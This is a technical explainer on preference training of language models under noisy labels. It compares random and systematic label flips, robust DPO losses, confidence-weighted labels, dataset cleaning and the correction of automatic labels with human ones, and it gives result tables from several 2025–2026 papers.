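*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that, with enough data, DPO brings the score difference between responses A and B to log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the share of labels that favour A. With clean labels it would be log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer A. If p is 80% and 20% of labels are flipped at random, q is 68% and A's lead shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. Random flips don't reverse the order as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels.

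Systematic labelling errors can reverse the preference a model learns. Suppose the better response is a refusal in 20% of pairs. A classifier that always picks the response that doesn't refuse, but makes no other mistakes, is 80% accurate, the same as one that mislabels a random 20% of pairs. The random errors would leave four fifths of the refusal pairs correctly labelled, so a model could still learn when to refuse. A model trained on the first classifier's labels would learn never to refuse, and ten times as many of those labels would only reinforce this error.

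Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared the two types of error on hh-rlhf. They flipped labels either at random or by length, so that shorter responses tended to win, and then trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion weights. The table shows how often the trained model ranked held-out pairs correctly. Dr. DPO is an earlier variant of DPO designed to tolerate noise. GAPO, their own method, reduces the influence of pairs whose ranking weakens most when the model's weights change slightly.

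| Method and type of flip | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| DPO, by length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Dr. DPO, by length | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 44.9% |
| GAPO, random | 66.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 62.8% | 59.8% |
| GAPO, by length | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.6% | 52.0% |

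For DPO, flipping 10% of pairs by length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. The 51.7% accuracy with 10% flipped by length may be an unlucky run, since accuracy was higher with twice as many flips. The other two methods show a weaker version of the same pattern, losing about 4 points when 10% of pairs were flipped by length and about 1 point when 10% were flipped at random. Dr. DPO also failed to protect against length-based flips, and it did worse than guessing when 20% or more of pairs were flipped this way.

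Some systematic errors do little harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on ratings hardly changed when the ratings contained a systematic shift, whereas random errors gradually made it worse. A shift that affects every rating alike probably leaves the preferred response the same in most pairs. Systematic errors are dangerous when they are linked to a feature that differs between the two responses, such as length or refusal.

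Labelling errors in real data are rarely uniform. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Errors on such pairs do relatively little harm, because a 52–48 preference is almost a tie and reversing it misleads the model only slightly. But tests of noise-resistant methods often flip labels uniformly. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, swaps up to 30% of pairs independently at random. Good results on such a test are weak evidence that a method can handle labels from a classifier that favours long answers.

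### Three changes to the loss

If a team knows roughly how often its labels are wrong, it can build the error rate into training. Let m be the recorded winner's lead in DPO's score, so that the ordinary loss is −log σ(m). The three main alternatives are:

- **Label smoothing:** −(1 − e) × log σ(m) − e × log σ(−m)
- **Robust DPO:** [−(1 − e) × log σ(m) + e × log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2e)
- **Flip-rate likelihood:** −log[(1 − e) × σ(m) + e × σ(−m)]

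Label smoothing treats every label as a soft label of 1 − e. The loss for a pair is lowest at a lead of log((1 − e) / e), or 1.39 for e = 0.2, so training doesn't push the model to become extremely confident about any pair. This limits the harm from memorising wrong labels but doesn't correct them. If 90% of people prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, 74% of the labels favour A. Ordinary DPO would settle at 74%, and smoothing would lower that to 64%.

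Chowdhury and colleagues designed the robust DPO loss so that its average over random label flips equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels. In the example, it settles at (0.74 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4) = 90%, the true value. This method applies the Rogan–Gladen correction for class shares to a training loss.

Smoothing lowers each pair's weight in the update, and robust DPO raises it. In ordinary DPO, this weight is between 0 and 1 and falls as the model learns to rank the pair as labelled. Smoothing subtracts e from it, and robust DPO adds e / (1 − 2e), which is 2 when e is 0.4. Robust DPO therefore also pushes the model harder in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, and relies on correct pairs to outnumber them. Because the added term stops the weight from shrinking towards zero, a model that can memorise a small dataset may keep widening the gap between the two responses in each pair without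 limit.

The flip-rate likelihood models the flips directly. With enough data, a flexible model trained with it also settles at 90% in the example. A single pair can add at most −log e to the loss, or 1.61 for e = 0.2, so labels that the model gives a very low probability have little effect on training. That helps if the model is right, but it also means that correct labels do little to fix a confident mistake.

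All three formulas assume a single error rate below 50% that applies to every pair, and none can correct the errors of the classifier that never picks refusals. They also need a value for the error rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, and a team with hand-labelled test pairs can measure it. But the measurement is imprecise for a weak classifier. If 150 of 250 test labels are correct, the error rate could be anywhere from 34% to 46%, and the factor 1 / (1 − 2e) in robust DPO could be from about 3 to 13.

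Chowdhury and colleagues ran their main test on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to judge which was more positive. They randomly flipped the labels on 40% of 10,000 training pairs and trained GPT-2 to write positive reviews. The average score was 0.99 with clean labels. With flipped labels, it was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for smoothing and 0.99 for robust DPO. Smoothing helped when they trained a separate reward model first, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.87, but the robust loss reached 0.94. Robust DPO corrects for exactly this kind of random flip. Its advantage was smaller on hh-rlhf, with an assumed error rate of 10%. There, Llama 2 7B's win rate rose by 51% over the starting model with robust DPO, 46% with ordinary DPO and 39% with smoothing.

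### Weighting each pair by the classifier's confidence

A classifier also estimates how likely each of its labels is to be wrong, which a single error rate ignores. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use these estimates in a method called confidence-weighted preference optimisation:

1. Train a small language model, with 125 million or 500 million weights, to score responses. It learns from the human labels on part of the dataset, usually 30%, with the Bradley–Terry loss.
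2. Score both responses in every remaining pair and label the higher-scoring one as chosen.
3. Train a larger model on these pairs with DPO or a similar method, multiplying each pair's loss by 2 × (σ(margin) − 0.5), where the margin is the difference between the two scores.

A pair with equal scores gets a weight of 0. A margin of 1 gives a weight of 0.46, and a margin of 3 gives 0.91. Since σ(margin) is the small model's estimate of the probability that its label is correct, the weight equals 1 − 2e, where e is the estimated error rate for that pair.

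This weighting is sensible if the estimates are accurate. Suppose half the labels are 90% accurate and the other half are random. With equal weights, overall accuracy is 70% and each label is worth 0.16 clean ones on average. With weights of 0.8 and 0, the average rises to 0.32 because the random half no longer adds noise. Afzali and colleagues call the weight well calibrated, but the formula only guarantees a value between 0 and 1. An overconfident small model would still give wrong labels too much weight.

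The small models matched human labels on only 62–64% of pairs when the team combined the helpful and harmless portions of hh-rlhf, but the larger models still did well. The table compares training on all the human labels with training on weighted automatic labels from a small model trained on 30% of the human labels. The score is the percentage of prompts on which a reward model rated the trained model's answer above its answer from before preference training.

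| Dataset | OPT 1.3B, all human labels | OPT 1.3B, weighted | Qwen2.5 7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5 7B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf, harmless | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| hh-rlhf, helpful | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| hh-rlhf, both | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

Weighted labels did better in seven of the eight comparisons and worse in the other, which was for OPT on both portions of hh-rlhf. The method scored 70.3% with human labels for 20% of the data, compared with 69.7% when all the human labels were used.

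That lead of 0.6 points is too small to mean much, because every result comes from a single training run. When the team split the test data into three parts, scores typically had a standard deviation of 1 to 5 points between parts, and that doesn't include variation between training runs. The 20% is also too large to count as a small hand-labelled set. Afzali and colleagues put it at 34,000 pairs, 68 times as many as the linear probe used. But they also report that 70,781 hh-rlhf training pairs remained after they removed long ones, and 20% of those would be about 14,000.

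The comparison may also be unfair because one large model may have started out weaker. Before preference training, each learned to imitate the chosen responses, which were picked by the small model in one case and by people in the other. If the score compares each model with its own starting point, a weaker start makes a high score easier. Two other checks still support the method. When the two trained Qwen models were compared directly, the reward model rated the answers of the one trained on weighted labels higher on more than half of the prompts in all four datasets. With GPT-4 as the judge, the weighted methods beat the best alternative by an average of 4.7 points.

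The small model is useful only for the type of response it learned from. The team also used it to judge new responses that the large model wrote during training, but performance was well below that of a dedicated reward model. They attribute this to distribution shift, since the large model's responses increasingly differed from those in the original pairs.

### Keep, remove or reverse?

Before training begins, cleaning methods flag labels that look wrong. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 of these methods on hh-rlhf, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Some use GPT-4o to score both responses. Others use reward models, either eight trained on the dataset itself or the votes of six public ones. The rest use simple measures, such as how complex a prompt is. Most methods have one version that removes suspicious pairs and another that reverses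 their labels.

The team trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave each trained model's answers.

| Treatment | hh-rlhf | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judges, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judges, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
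| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest score on all four datasets, and no other method improved on the uncleaned data in all of them. Majority-vote removal raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training method, but in only 11 of 16 cases with four other base models.

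Reversing labels usually did worse than removing the pairs. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had flagged and found that the prompt was often the problem. Some prompts were just greetings, and others asked for product descriptions without naming a product. Reversing the label can't repair such a pair, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

If we treat label errors as random flips, we can work out a rough rule for this choice. Suppose 20% of all labels are wrong and a filter flags a fifth of the pairs. Removing the flagged pairs also removes correct labels, so it increases the information in the dataset only if more than about 34% of the flagged labels are wrong. Reversing the labels is better than removing the pairs only above about 70%. The Skywork-Reward-V2 team gained from reversing labels, and people had agreed with 92% of a sample of its reversals.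 Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of labels at random and found that only 30% of labels were wrong in the fifth of pairs to which GAPO gave the least weight. Dropping all of those pairs would slightly reduce the information in the dataset, so giving them less weight is safer.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that their benchmark has no ground truth for which labels are wrong. It therefore measures whether the trained model scores higher, but not how many errors a method finds or how many good labels it discards. One method they tested kept the 6,000 most complex prompts without using the preference labels. On hh-rlhf, the resulting model won or tied 76% of 200 comparisons with the model trained on uncleaned data, the best result for that dataset. The benefit of cleaning may therefore come as much from better prompts as from fewer wrong labels.

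Some of the results are also optimistic, because for methods that remove a fixed share of pairs, Yeh and Li tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reported the best result. They say the best share to remove is between 20% and 30%, but on UltraFeedback, removing pairs according to the gap between the two responses' reward scores lowered the average reward at every share they tried.

### Correcting automatic labels with human ones

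Weighting and cleaning both depend on a model to recognise doubtful labels, so neither can detect an error that the model makes confidently. Human labels can. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* applies the idea behind prediction-powered inference to training. The models in question turn random noise into a picture step by step, and each preference pair consists of two pictures for the same prompt. With L for the DPO loss, the new loss is

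average of L(automatic label) over all pairs + average of [L(human label) − L(automatic label)] over the human-labelled pairs.

The second term estimates how far the automatic labels distort the loss and removes that distortion. If a quarter of the pairs have human labels and every pair counts equally, a human label that contradicts the automatic one shifts that pair's training target by four times the difference between the two labels. In the experiments the factor was two, because each batch contained equal numbers of pairs with and without human labels.

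The team used 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images. They kept the human labels for 1,250 pairs and had Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, label the other 3,750. Its labels matched the human ones for 83% of those pairs, but it tended to favour a consistent style and give too little weight to photographic realism. The table shows average scores for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on PickScore, an automatic measure of how much people would like an image. The standard deviations across random seeds are only 0.01 to 0.02.

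| Training labels | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 automatic, simply mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same labels with the correction | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Adding the automatic labels without the correction made almost no difference, while adding them with it worked as well as having four times as many human labels. On a second dataset, where the automatic labels agreed with people 93% of the time, the correction had less to fix and the gain was only 0.02 to 0.03. About 20 people also compared the images without knowing which model had made them. Leaving out ties, they preferred the model trained with the correction to the one trained on the simple mixture in 54% of comparisons, with an interval from 50.4% to 57.7%. They preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to the one trained with the correction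 by a similar margin.

The team had also used PickScore to select the 5,000 pairs, which could have favoured methods that suit PickScore, but the correction still helped when they drew pairs at random. Label smoothing did worse than the correction, as expected when the errors follow a pattern.

The correction removes bias on average, but it can't make up for automatic labels that carry no information. When half of the automatic labels were wrong at random, the corrected model scored 21.65, which was better than the simple mixture's 21.56 but worse than the 21.76 from human labels alone. A team should therefore always train a version on only its human labels for comparison.

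As with class shares, the correction needs human labels that the classifier did not learn from. In the image experiments, correcting labels that a model had produced by self-training raised the score only from 21.79 to 21.84. A team with 1,000 human labels could split them in half, train a classifier on each half, and use each classifier to label the other half, as in cross-prediction.

### Can filtered automatic labels beat human ones?

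Afzali and colleagues also trained models on only the 30% of automatic labels with the highest confidence. On hh-rlhf, OPT 1.3B scored 67.7% when trained on these labels and 64.4% when trained on human labels. But in another experiment with what appears to be the same set-up, the model trained on human labels scored 71.5%. The filtered labels therefore gave a better result only if 64.4% is the correct baseline.

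If they did win, one explanation is that filtering removes noise. Afzali and colleagues show a pair on which the small model disagreed with people, and both responses are "You're welcome." The human label for that pair is arbitrary, and the method gives it a weight of 0.03. Another pair is evidence against this explanation. A user wants to avoid paying taxes and both responses are about downloading something, yet the small model is almost 100% confident in its choice.

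Noise removal alone would have to raise accuracy a lot to make up for the discarded labels. If crowdworkers give the settled answer in about 75.5% of pairs, as estimated earlier for hh-rlhf, each of their labels carries as much information as 0.26 clean ones. A filtered set with 30% as many labels would therefore need to be about 97% accurate to match the full set. That may be possible for very easy pairs, but a small model that matches people on 62–64% of all pairs is unlikely to be that accurate on 30% of them.

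The gain could instead come from the choice of pairs. Clear-cut pairs may be better training material whoever labels them, especially when a model passes over the data five times and can memorise contradictory labels. Training on the human labels for the same 30% of pairs that the classifier labelled confidently would test this. If the results are as good or better, the classifier is useful for selecting pairs, but its labels are no improvement on the human ones.

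Filtering also discards pairs on which people disagree for good reasons, as they often did in the datasets Zhang and colleagues studied. Classifiers tend to label these pairs with low confidence, and reward models in a committee tend to disagree on them, so filters remove them first. A model trained on the remaining pairs may get better at giving clear, direct answers but learn less about difficult requests or minority views.

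The hh-rlhf results were scored by Skywork-Reward-V2, and its scores may not reflect this loss. Its human annotators skipped the closest comparisons, and the model also gives higher scores to direct replies. When a user asked how to keep a nature journal, it gave 15.4 to a short set of instructions and −7.9 to a reply that asked what kind of journal the user wanted. To find out what filtering removes, a team would need to collect several human judgements on each of a few hundred test pairs and report results separately for pairs on which people agreed and pairs on which they disagreed.
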